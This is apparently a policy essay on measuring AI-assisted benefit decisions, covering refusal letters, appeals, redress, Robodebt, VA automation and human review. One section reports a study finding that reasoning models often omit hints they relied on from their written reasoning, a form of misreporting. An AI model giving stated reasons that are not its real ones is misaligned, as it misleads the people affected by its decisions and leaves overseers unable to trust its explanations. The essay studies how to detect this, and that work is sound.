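Auditors have to check each letter for both the rule and the fact. If 90% of letters name the rule and 80% name the fact, the share that name both could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. A random sample of 400 letters gives a margin of error of about five points at worst. Auditors also need the case file, because a letter can cite a fact that the file doesn't contain.

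An agent should do well on this measure, since it can easily write a full paragraph where a busy official may reach for a stock phrase. But it could also produce letters that seem to give reasons and don't. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design for *Two Means to an End Goal*, which distinguishes descriptive from normative explanations. Roughly, a descriptive explanation covers how a system reached its result, and a normative one covers why the result is justified. Auditors should fail an explanation such as "Your file received a high risk score" because it is only descriptive and names no rule.

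The experts also thought that explanations achieve little if the policy behind the system conflicts with people's rights. In the Dutch childcare scandal, for example, a clear letter would have told parents why they owed €10,000 over a missing €200, but they would still have owed the money.

### Can the person say why?

A letter can state the rule and the fact behind a decision and still confuse the reader. Abiri recommends short letters in plain language for decisions with serious consequences. To test whether people understand its letters, an agency can contact a random sample of refused claimants a week or two later. It should ask them why they were refused, what would have had to be different for the claim to succeed, and how long they have to challenge the decision, then score their answers against the case file.

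The questions should be open-ended, because people who guess from four options will be right a quarter of the time. If 40% of recipients understand the letter and the rest guess, 40 + (60 ÷ 4) = 55% will answer correctly.

The denominator matters here too. If an agency sends 500 refusal letters, 350 people open them and 210 of those can give the reason, the agency could report a success rate of 60%, even though only 42% of the people it refused know why. In Michigan, where the agency's emails did not mention fraud and its letters went to old addresses, the gap would probably have been much wider. Paid volunteers reading a sample letter at home are a poor substitute for real claimants because the volunteers have all received and opened it.

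### Is the stated reason the real one?

A language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints at the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, but nobody can tell from reading a decision letter whether a newer model has the same fault.

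Officials also make up their minds first and find reasons afterwards. The difference is that an agency can rerun an agent:

1. Take a refused claim and find the decisive fact in the letter.
2. Change that fact so that the claimant meets the rule, and change every document that mentions it, so that the file does not contradict itself.
3. Run the agent again, with the same model version and instructions.
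4. Run the unchanged file again too, to see how often the result flips by chance.

Suppose testers take 200 refusals, alter each claim so that the stated reason for refusal no longer applies, and run both versions through the agent again. The agent grants 150 of the altered claims but only 6 of the unaltered ones, so random variation between runs explains few of the changes. An official then reviews the 50 altered claims that the agent still refuses. In 30 of them, there was another valid ground for refusal that the letter left out, so a claimant who disproved the stated reason would have been refused again. In the other 20, there was no other ground, so 10% of the 200 letters gave a reason that did not determine the decision.

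This comes very close to the explanation the CJEU suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. An agency could run the test on every refusal before sending the letter, then truthfully tell the worker that proof of an objection to the pay cut would have changed the outcome. But it has to keep the exact model version, because if the vendor has since replaced the model, the test is of a different system.

### Could the person answer first?

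Many refusals are based on evidence from someone other than the claimant, such as an employer's statement or a wage database. The claimant in Mathews v. Eldridge at least had the chance to reply in writing before his payments stopped.

share heard = refusals where the person saw the adverse evidence and had time to reply ÷ refusals that relied on such evidence

In a hypothetical set of 400 refusals, 240 relied on outside evidence. The agency messaged the claimant about that evidence in 180 of the 240 cases. It allowed at least two weeks for a reply in 150 of these, and 120 of those claimants opened the message in time. The agency could report that it contacted 75% of the people concerned, but only 50% had a real chance to answer. MiDAS, which sent questionnaires, would have scored well on a measure that counted only messages sent.

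An agent could bring this share close to 100%, because it can write to the worker within minutes of the employer's reply, in whatever language the worker reads. Workers' answers would also prevent some premature decisions. But a chance to answer is useful only if the answer can change the result, so the agency should count how often it does. If 100 claimants reply and no outcome changes, someone should check whether the replies are being considered.

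An agency that introduces these messages gradually can measure their value in the *Mathews* sense by choosing at random who gets them first and having auditors re-decide 1,000 refusals from each group. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong without the message and 7% with it. The message then prevents three wrong refusals in every hundred, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If preventing each one is worth $3,000, the message is worth $90 per case. Some claimants go without the message during the rollout, which is hard to defend if the agency could have given it to everyone at once, but choosing at random is at least fair if it couldn't.

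### What surveys find

Whether people feel fairly treated is a separate question, and researchers mostly study it with survey experiments, in which participants read different versions of an invented scenario. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, handled either by officials, as now, or by AI with clear benefits. Some of the AI versions also included one risk. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

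| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| Same, but people cannot properly challenge it | below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| Same, but the state comes to depend on it | below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Same, but nobody can see how it decides | below 3.21 | 5.43 |

The promise of benefits raised trust by half a point, a moderate standardised effect of 0.36, but also made people feel slightly less in control (0.25). A single paragraph about a risk had a much larger effect on the feeling of control (0.84 to 0.89) and cancelled the gain in trust. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger "failure by success", where early gains win people over and they notice the drawbacks later.

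The study is weaker evidence about the effect of a human decider than it may seem. The AI versions included benefits and the version with officials did not, so the extra trust may be a response to better service, whoever provides it. Participants also had not lost any money, and the questions were about government in general. Someone whose rent depends on the decision may react quite differently.

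Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020) tested the effect of human involvement more directly, in a study of 572 people on EU policy. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. When AI worked together with elected politicians, they rated the process and its results no worse than the politicians' own work, though they still considered the existing system the most democratic. Casework is a different setting, but the pattern suggests that people object more to the lack of human involvement than to the use of AI. If so, an agency can win acceptance by adding an official who approves everything the AI decides.

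Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) provides the evidence on explanations that is closest to casework. It used two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection. The effects differed between the scenarios, so an agency shouldn't assume that what works for permits will work for fraud.

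### Why acceptance can rise while fairness does not

Abiri, drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler, notes that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get an explanation they can follow. But a poor explanation can have the same effect. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had people ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When they had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of those asked let them in. When they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, 93% did, almost the same as with a real reason. With twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. The study had only 120 participants, and losing a benefit is more like the twenty-page request than the five-page one. But a fluent agent's refusal letter also imitates a real reason far better than the empty reason in the experiment did.

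People also judge decisions with very little information. The worker with the pay cut sees only one letter, not the employer's statement, the other claims or the office's error rate. Whether the worker accepts the decision therefore depends on the letter's tone and on whether the worker won, so an agency can raise acceptance by improving the tone without making better decisions.

A survey can detect this if the agency knows which of its refusals were wrong. Suppose the agency tries three versions of its refusal letter, and 10% of refusals are wrong whichever version it sends.

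| Letter | Accept, correctly refused | Accept, wrongly refused | Accept, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old letter | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| Friendlier letter | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| Letter with the rule and the decisive fact | 55% | 20% | 52% |

The friendlier letter has higher overall acceptance, but it leads most of the wrongly refused people to accept a mistake, and they are unlikely to appeal. The letter that gives the rule and the fact helps people tell a right refusal from a wrong one. The figure to report is the gap between the first two columns, which is 2 points for the friendlier letter and 35 for the other.

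The agency can get these numbers cheaply from the audit in which officials re-decide a sample of refusals without seeing the first result. It has to ask the people in the sample whether they accept their refusal before it tells any of them that the refusal was wrong.

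## Measuring appeals and redress

A good refusal letter gives the worker with the pay cut something to dispute, but the worker still has to appeal and win. Agencies usually describe this stage with two figures. The appeal rate is the share of refusals that people appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of appeals that change the decision. Neither shows how many wrongly refused people end up with what they were owed. For that, a scorecard needs the redress rate:

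redress rate = wrong refusals later put right ÷ all wrong refusals

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 2% of the other 800, there are 20 + 16 = 36 appeals. The tribunal corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes that reach it and upholds every correct refusal. So 20% of refusals were wrong, and appeals corrected 18 of the 200 mistakes, or 9%. The agency could still cite the 3.6% appeal rate as a sign of general satisfaction, while its critics could cite the 50% success rate of appeals to suggest that half of all refusals were wrong.

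The overturn rate is a poor guide to error because the people who appeal select themselves. A second office with far better decisions can have almost the same rate:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 40 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 10% | 50% |
| All appeals | 36 | 39 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 18 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 46% |
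| Redress rate | 9% | 45% |

Only a random audit of refusals can supply the second row, and without it nobody can tell the two offices apart.

An agency can also lower its overturn rate by conceding strong cases before the hearing. If Office A concedes 12 of the 18 appeals it would have lost, the tribunal decides 24 appeals and overturns 6, and the rate falls from 50% to 25%. The same 18 people get their money, 12 of them sooner, so the scorecard should count concessions as overturned decisions.

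### What official figures leave out

Michigan's review of its fraud findings allows a rare estimate of the actual redress rate, because the state re-examined cases that nobody had appealed. Claimants had settled 4,955 cases through appeals, and the review reversed about 44,000 of the rest. Even if all those appeals succeeded, they corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings.

Australia publishes more recent figures. People there can take most federal decisions to a national tribunal, which decides the case afresh. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives the tribunal caseloads of four agencies from July 2023 to May 2024.

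| Agency | New appeals | Finalised | Still open | Median weeks to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (benefits, child support) | 9,068 | 10,682 | 2,484 | 16 |
| National Disability Insurance Agency | 3,593 | 3,677 | 2,754 | 26 |
| Comcare (workers' compensation) | 1,223 | 1,126 | 1,322 | 44 |
| Home Affairs (visas, citizenship) | 26,915 | 22,049 | 59,949 | 127 |

These figures help in judging delay. Home Affairs received almost 5,000 more appeals than the tribunal finalised, so its queue was still growing. But the figures don't include an overturn rate or the number of refusals to compare with the number of appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that only Comcare consistently tracked and reported overturn, settlement and withdrawal rates.

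An overturn rate would cover very little of the disability agency's work anyway, since 98% of appeals against it in 2022–23 ended without a tribunal decision. The agency explained that people often send new evidence once they appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that the original decisions may also have been poor, or that the agency may never have told people what to send. An agency can find out by recording why each appeal succeeded or settled:

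| Why the person won | What the agency should fix |
|---|---|
| The evidence was already in the file | How the official or AI agent reads files |
| New evidence that nobody had asked for | Fact-finding, since the decision was premature |
| New evidence that the person had not sent when asked | The request, which may have been unclear or never arrived |
| The agency had the law wrong | The rule, for everyone it affected |

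### Who gives up

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to demand repayment of welfare benefits, raised 794,000 false debts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that about one in 2,000 of them reached the tribunal on appeal.

Carney blames the process more than the people. People first had to ask the official who made the decision to reconsider, a step the department required although the law did not. A review officer then looked at the case, with a target of 49 days that the agency often missed. The department also delayed the formal decision that people needed before they could go to the tribunal. Nobody knows how many gave up, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its records.

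Explanations and legal advice seem to affect how appeals end. When benefit claimants go to the tribunal for a second review, up to 81% of cases settle. By then the agency has usually given them a fuller explanation, and the tribunal has often arranged for them to speak to a legal aid lawyer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not firmly establish why so many settle. It did find that some citizenship applicants withdraw once officials properly explain the refusal, so better explanations at the start could also prevent hopeless appeals.

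This research covers the obstacles to appealing better than it covers which people they stop. An agency could use its audit to find out, by comparing the wrongly refused people who appealed with those who didn't. If 15% of the native speakers in that sample appealed and only 5% of everyone else did, native speakers would be three times as likely to challenge a mistake.

### Living without the money

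Time to remedy is the time between the wrong decision and the day the person receives the money. Tribunal figures start later, when someone lodges an appeal. At Services Australia, seven weeks of internal review and 16 weeks at the tribunal already add up to 23 weeks. By then, a worker owed A$400 a week would be missing A$9,200.

The scorecard should show the share of appeals during which the agency kept paying. Continued payment has a cost. If 100 people keep receiving A$400 a week for 23 weeks, the agency pays out A$920,000. If half of them win, it owed them A$460,000 anyway, but it must reclaim the other A$460,000 from people who may have spent it on rent. Some people might also appeal only to keep the payments going.

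These objections are much weaker when the dispute is about a debt, because the agency loses only time if it waits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, recommended that the agency collect nothing while someone disputes a debt. But collection can continue even after staff record a pause. Evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment although her file said recovery was on hold. The agency eventually explained that a computer made the calls and staff could not override it. An agency should count the calls and deductions it makes during open appeals, with a target of zero.

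### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in September 2016. It used fixed rules and no language model. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, sets out the process:

1. The tax office supplied the pay that an employer had reported for a person, often for a whole year.
2. The software spread that pay evenly over the fortnights of the period.
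3. It compared each average with the income the person had declared for that fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person did not reply, or the department did not accept the explanation, it raised a debt and usually added a 10% "recovery fee". It then took the money from benefits or tax refunds, or sent in debt collectors.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then has no work for sixteen, claims benefit for those sixteen and truthfully declares no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software spreads evenly over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. To simplify the benefit rules, assume that people lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$150 a fortnight. The software calculates an overpayment of (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 for each of the sixteen fortnights,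 or A$2,800. With the 10% fee, the bill comes to A$3,080, although the worker owes nothing.

Averaging income gives the right answer only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't. MiDAS in Michigan had the same flaw with quarterly pay. Australian officials had long compared tax and benefit records, but before Robodebt they reviewed the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for details. That produced about 20,000 debts a year. Carney gives a figure of 20,000 a week under Robodebt, which must be a peak, since 794,000 debts over four years is fewer than 4,000 a week.

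The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Staff stopped asking employers for details, and people had to disprove the department's figure themselves. The search for overpayments went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2016, someone could therefore need payslips from six years earlier. The department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the government went ahead without changing the law.

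### Hundreds of lost appeals

Terry Carney, the law professor who wrote the 2026 article, was also a member of the tribunal. In March 2017 he ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Before deciding, he had asked the department specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It sent a written submission that skipped two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

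The department found no grounds to challenge the ruling, so it accepted the outcome for that one person and kept averaging incomes for everyone else. It did not mention the ruling in later cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read the ruling.

Kyrou counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The department lost on this point in about 79% of those cases and did not appeal any of the losses. Carney counts about 210 rulings against the scheme, probably because he uses a narrower definition.

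The tribunal's first-level rulings were private, but an appeal would have led to a public hearing and usually a published decision. In May 2018 a department lawyer advised against challenging one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department justified continuing to use averaging by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected it, although it could have appealed to settle the disagreement and chose not to.

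### The courts and the compensation

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. That month, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court declared a debt raised this way unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action over the debts for about A$1.8 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation.

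The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. The judge who approved the settlement had not seen some of the evidence it uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed for more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* breaks this down into A$475 million for victims, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs.

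A judge approved the Robodebt class action settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. SBS News also reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide.

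In September 2026, Parliament passed a law exempting the payments from both tax and the income test for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that financed the class action has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Victims are receiving this compensation more than nine years after Carney's ruling.

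### How fast a lost appeal changes the rule

An ordinary scorecard would have recorded Robodebt's lost appeals as a few hundred corrected cases. It would have missed that the department kept using the method that lost. The measure it needed is:

time to general correction = date the agency stops using a rejected rule − date it first lost an appeal over that rule

This was 32 months, counted from Carney's first ruling. The agency should also report how many earlier decisions under the same rule it has reopened, since stopping a bad rule does not help the people it has already harmed.

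Suppose 60 of Office A's 200 wrong refusals happened because its AI agent treats anyone who worked even one more shift after a pay cut as having accepted the lower rate. Five of the 60 people appeal and win. If the office pays only those five, its redress rate stays at 9%. If it also corrects the agent's instruction and reopens the other 55 cases, it will have put right 73 of its 200 mistakes, or 37%. Reopening those cases would help about three times as many people as all of the office's appeals.

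A department that rewrote its rules after every tribunal defeat would treat people less consistently, because tribunal members disagree with one another and many rulings depend on the facts of one case. But it can still decide within, say, 28 days whether to apply a ruling to everyone, appeal it, or publish its reasons for thinking that the ruling affects only one person. The scorecard would then count the rulings that got no response, of which Robodebt would have had hundreds.

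AI agents should make errors faster to correct, because an agency can change an agent's instructions much sooner than it can retrain thousands of officials. Finding the people affected by an error is harder. Royal Commission staff had to search the tribunal's debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. An agent could record the rule and the decisive fact behind each decision, so that finding everyone refused on the same ground would take minutes.

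### Has Australia fixed it?

A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions with important legal conclusions, and it can order an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems and can send a case to a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. Kyrou, a judge who went on to lead the new tribunal, argued that a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

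A dispute over how to allocate pay to benefit fortnights was an early test. In August 2024 a ruling by a panel of the old tribunal cast doubt on the department's method. The department announced in October that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. In December the new tribunal's president formally reported a systemic issue, but the council that received the report declined to hold an inquiry. By July 2026 the High Court had clarified the rules (Dino, 2026, *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*). Unlike with Robodebt, the department paused recovery and published its position, but people still waited nearly two years for a clear answer.

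Carney is less confident than Kyrou because a tribunal can act only on the cases that reach it. From April 2022, the software that cancelled unemployment payments did not match the law, and the tribunal never detected this. The new tribunal is also slow to publish its decisions. It had finalised 4,358 cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by July.

### When AI writes the appeal and the file

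AI could lower many of the barriers that Carney describes. For someone who can't get a lawyer, a language model can explain a refusal, find the relevant rule, list the evidence to collect and draft the appeal for free. If this help raised the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 10% to 30%, and the share of correctly refused people who appeal from 2% to 20%, Office A would face 220 appeals, 60 from people wrongly refused and 160 from people correctly refused. If the tribunal still corrected nine in ten of the mistakes that reach it, 54 people would win.

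The redress rate triples to 27%, but the overturn rate falls from 50% to 25%. An agency that watched only the overturn rate might conclude that its decisions had improved. The tribunal would also have six times as many appeals to hear, and waits would grow unless it got more staff. There is little evidence yet on whether AI mostly brings in people with good cases.

An agency's own AI can make appeals harder. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) considers the US tax agency's pilot, in which an agent summarises a taxpayer's reply before an employee decides. In its hypothetical example, a woman proves her new address with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The summary reads "address documents provided", and the employee keeps the hold on her tax return. She can't tell whether the employee saw the letter, so she doesn't know to complain about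 it.

This is a thought experiment, and it is unclear from the public account of the pilot whether employees also get the original pages. But errors in the UK Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews showed that the risk is real. An agency can protect people by sending them the summary and a list of the documents the agent used. Auditors can check a sample of summaries against the original files and count how many left out something that could have changed the decision.

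### Designing for challenge

Contestability by design means designing a system from the start so that people can challenge its decisions. Schmude and colleagues distinguish formal challenges through the courts from challenges outside them, and individual complaints from collective action. They also note that most current AI systems are static, so people cannot question a decision or add information that would update it.

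A more open benefits agent could show the worker the facts behind the refusal and let them correct the one about accepting the lower rate and attach the email that objected to it. Submitting the correction would automatically create a formal decision open to appeal, pause any recovery and send the file to an official. This would prevent the department from delaying appeals by withholding a decision, as it did under Robodebt. The official would still have to check the new evidence, because some people would change facts until the agent approved their claim.

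None of this helps people who never look at their file, which is why collective challenges are needed. If the agency publishes its rules, an advice centre can test them on invented cases and contest any faulty rule on everyone's behalf. Abiri likewise calls for reviewer access to the system, published deadlines, and remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Such experts could have spotted the fault in averaging without waiting for anyone to appeal.

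Agencies may reasonably object that publishing the rules for fraud checks would help people cheat. The objection is much weaker for eligibility rules, which are supposed to be public law. Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, its privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use automated decision systems, though Carney expects they will not have to explain how the systems work.

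## Measuring human review and accountability

Agencies usually promise that an official decides every case and the AI only helps, a safeguard that applies before any appeal. When lawmakers asked whether automation could deny veterans' claims, Margarita Devlin of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) replied, "Our people are making the decisions", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

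Human review can mean that an official reads the whole file or that one approves forty recommendations an hour. Under guidance from EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, human oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A scorecard can test this by comparing the error rate before and after officials review cases.

The VA's own record shows why the claim needs testing. In 2020 the department began to automate benefits for the survivors of veterans who died of a service-related condition. The system scans documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules and, if the rules are met, grants the claim, authorises the payment and writes the letter, and no human need be involved. Claims that it can't grant go to staff. So the system never refuses anyone, as Devlin said of the VA's automation, but it does decide. (Devlin may have been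 thinking only of disability claims.)

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 automated decisions. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2% led to improper payments, which totalled at least $2.7 million. The VA also checked automated decisions against a less rigorous checklist than the one for human decisions. A 2022 law required the department to plan its modernisation on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", but the plan it sent to Congress did not fully explain that it already had an end-to-end system.

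### Do officials follow the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a machine's output without checking it. In selective acceptance, the reviewer follows the output when it matches what they already believe and overrules it when it doesn't.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people follow algorithms more readily than human experts, and whether they are more likely to follow advice that matches a stereotype. Participants used a predicted performance score to make a staffing decision about teachers. Some were told the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and other information in the file gave reason to doubt it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the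 algorithm's score than the expert's. The second, with 904, repeated that result and found that people were more likely to follow a score that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not trust the algorithm more than the expert either, and they showed no selective acceptance. The researchers suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade. The comparison with an expert also limits what the study can show, because an official who accepts all advice without checking it would treat both sources alike.

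In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) had participants decide cases alone, with software that applied fixed rules, or with a machine-learning model. The software sometimes gave wrong advice, but people still made more correct decisions with it than without it. Experience and explainable advice helped them notice wrong suggestions, though even experienced people missed some.

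Evidence from real offices is less encouraging. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and job-centre clerks could change the result. Niklas (2019), writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Some lacked time, some feared their supervisors, and some thought the software was objective, pressures that are absent from survey experiments.

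### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make things worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency's leaders can blame that official. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the oversight they propose, and then get public approval.

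One reply to Green is that weak review can still be worth having, since a reviewer who catches only four mistakes in ten helps those four claimants. Another is that a person can do things that have little to do with accuracy, such as listen to the worker whose pay was cut and take responsibility for the answer. But Green mainly criticizes agencies that have never checked whether their reviewers catch anything, and neither reply justifies that. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what share of mistakes reviewers catch, which an agency can measure.

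### What review adds

Two rates determine the effect of review. The catch rate is the share of the agent's mistakes that reviewers correct. The spoil rate is the share of its correct results that they change to wrong ones.

final error rate = agent's error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − agent's error rate) × spoil rate

Suppose an agent gets 8% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the mistakes but wrongly change 1% of the correct results. In 100,000 cases, reviewers correct 3,200 of the 8,000 mistakes and add 920 of their own, leaving 5,720 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.7%. If each review takes five minutes, the agency spends about 8,300 hours to avoid 2,280 mistakes, or under four hours for each, which is good value when a mistake can cost someone months of benefit.

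If the agent improves to get only 2% of cases wrong and the reviewers stay the same, the final error rate is 1.2% + 0.98% = 2.2%, so review slightly increases errors. Review breaks even at an agent error rate of about 2.4%.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This result may not apply to casework, which is not a visual search, but if the catch rate fell to 20%, the break-even point would rise to an agent error rate of 4.8%.

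An agency with a good AI agent should therefore probably stop asking officials to look briefly at every decision. If officials spent the same 8,300 hours only on the 20,000 refusals, they would have 25 minutes for each. Approvals would then go out unreviewed, as the VA's death benefits do, and would need a random audit.

### Three ways to test reviewers

Time per review is the easiest measure to collect. If a file takes fifteen minutes to read and the median review lasts four, most reviewers have not read the whole file. Long reviews are weaker evidence of reading, since a reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, so the agency should also log which documents the reviewer opened. Nevada's officials first thought three to five minutes would be enough to check a draft appeal ruling, and time logs would show how long referees actually spend.

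The override rate is the share of the agent's results that reviewers change. A very low rate is a bad sign if the agent is known to make mistakes, because reviewers cannot catch more errors than they change results:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ agent's error rate

If an audit finds that the agent is wrong in 8% of cases and reviewers override 0.5%, they catch at most about 6% of its mistakes. A higher override rate is little evidence by itself that reviewers catch more mistakes. The table compares the reviewers in the worked example with reviewers who change the same number of results at random.

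| Per 100,000 cases | Reviewers who check | Reviewers who guess |
|---|---|---|
| Results changed | 4,120 (4.1%) | 4,120 (4.1%) |
| Mistakes corrected | 3,200 | 330 |
| Correct results spoiled | 920 | 3,790 |
| Final error rate | 5.7% | 11.5% |

To measure the catch rate, an agency can put files with known mistakes in the queue. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The mistakes should be ones the agent has made, taken from an audit, because invented mistakes are often too obvious. Some should be omissions, such as a missing payslip that the agent's summary doesn't mention. The system has to stop a planted file before any letter goes out, and reviewers should know that the tests happen but not which files are tests.

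If reviewers catch 80 of 200 planted files with errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about seven points. That is precise enough to judge an office but not one employee, who might see ten of the files. Measuring the spoil rate requires planted files that are correct. If that rate is near 1%, a margin of 0.6 points requires about 1,000 of them.

Planted files can also expose selective acceptance. Suppose testers give one group of reviewers 100 wrong refusals under common Dutch names, and another group the same 100 under common Turkish names. If the first group catches 48 and the second catches 32, the 16-point gap is larger than chance would easily explain. An audit of the agent alone would miss this disparity, because the agent made the same mistakes in both sets.

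### Staff complaints at the VA

The VA's main tool for disability claims, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's records and compiles a summary sheet for the rater, the employee who decides the claim. An early version covered claims for high blood pressure. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that this version's summary sheets left out blood pressure readings and medication, got some readings wrong and gave too little context. Raters still had to read the full file, so the sheets did not reduce their work.

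The VA's inspector general checked 60 decisions and found 16 inaccurate. It traced the errors mainly to the project's instructions to raters, which differed from the VA's own manual. Even careful reviewers will catch few errors if their instructions are wrong.

The department's internal check gave 100% accuracy scores to summary sheets that the inspector general found deficient, and a contractor later found faults in every sheet it examined. One of the project's leaders conceded that the internal checkers may have been the wrong people because they were not experts in automation. The ordinary quality checks covered only three of the project's 183 decisions and found no errors.

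The VA has since improved the tool, and the inspector general signed off on its progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. By spring 2026 the tool covered more than 170 diagnostic codes, and the average wait for a decision had fallen from about five months to under three. Jason Anderson, a rater who left in May 2025, told the newsroom the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed.

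Complaints have continued. In July 2026, Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said claims technology was giving some VA employees incorrect information, Robles reported. In November, employees described mistakes by an automated tool that can delay or deny benefits, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026).

Neither complaints nor the VA's published figures show how common the mistakes are. In spring 2026, raters correctly decided about 94% of individual medical issues, below the 98% target, and 84% of whole claims. The VA points out that the 94% is up from 90%. Some observers blame the earlier fall on the inexperience of 10,000 new employees. A national average doesn't distinguish a new rater's mistake from one caused by a bad summary sheet. The VA could tell the two apart by logging every correction that raters like Anderson make to a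 sheet, and by comparing their decisions with and without a sheet on a random sample of claims.

### What the file has to contain

The IRS fraud pilot that Bracken reported raises the same problem at an earlier stage, because the employee decides on a file that an agent assembled. Contestability points out that the public account leaves open whether the IRS will keep the summary, the material behind it and the version of the tool, and whether it will tell taxpayers that an agent was involved.

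Consider the hypothetical taxpayer whose employer's letter never made it into the summary. To find out what went wrong, an appeal officer would need five things:

| What the agency keeps | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer's original pages | Whether the letter arrived |
| A log of the pages the agent read, skipped or couldn't open | Whether the agent read the letter |
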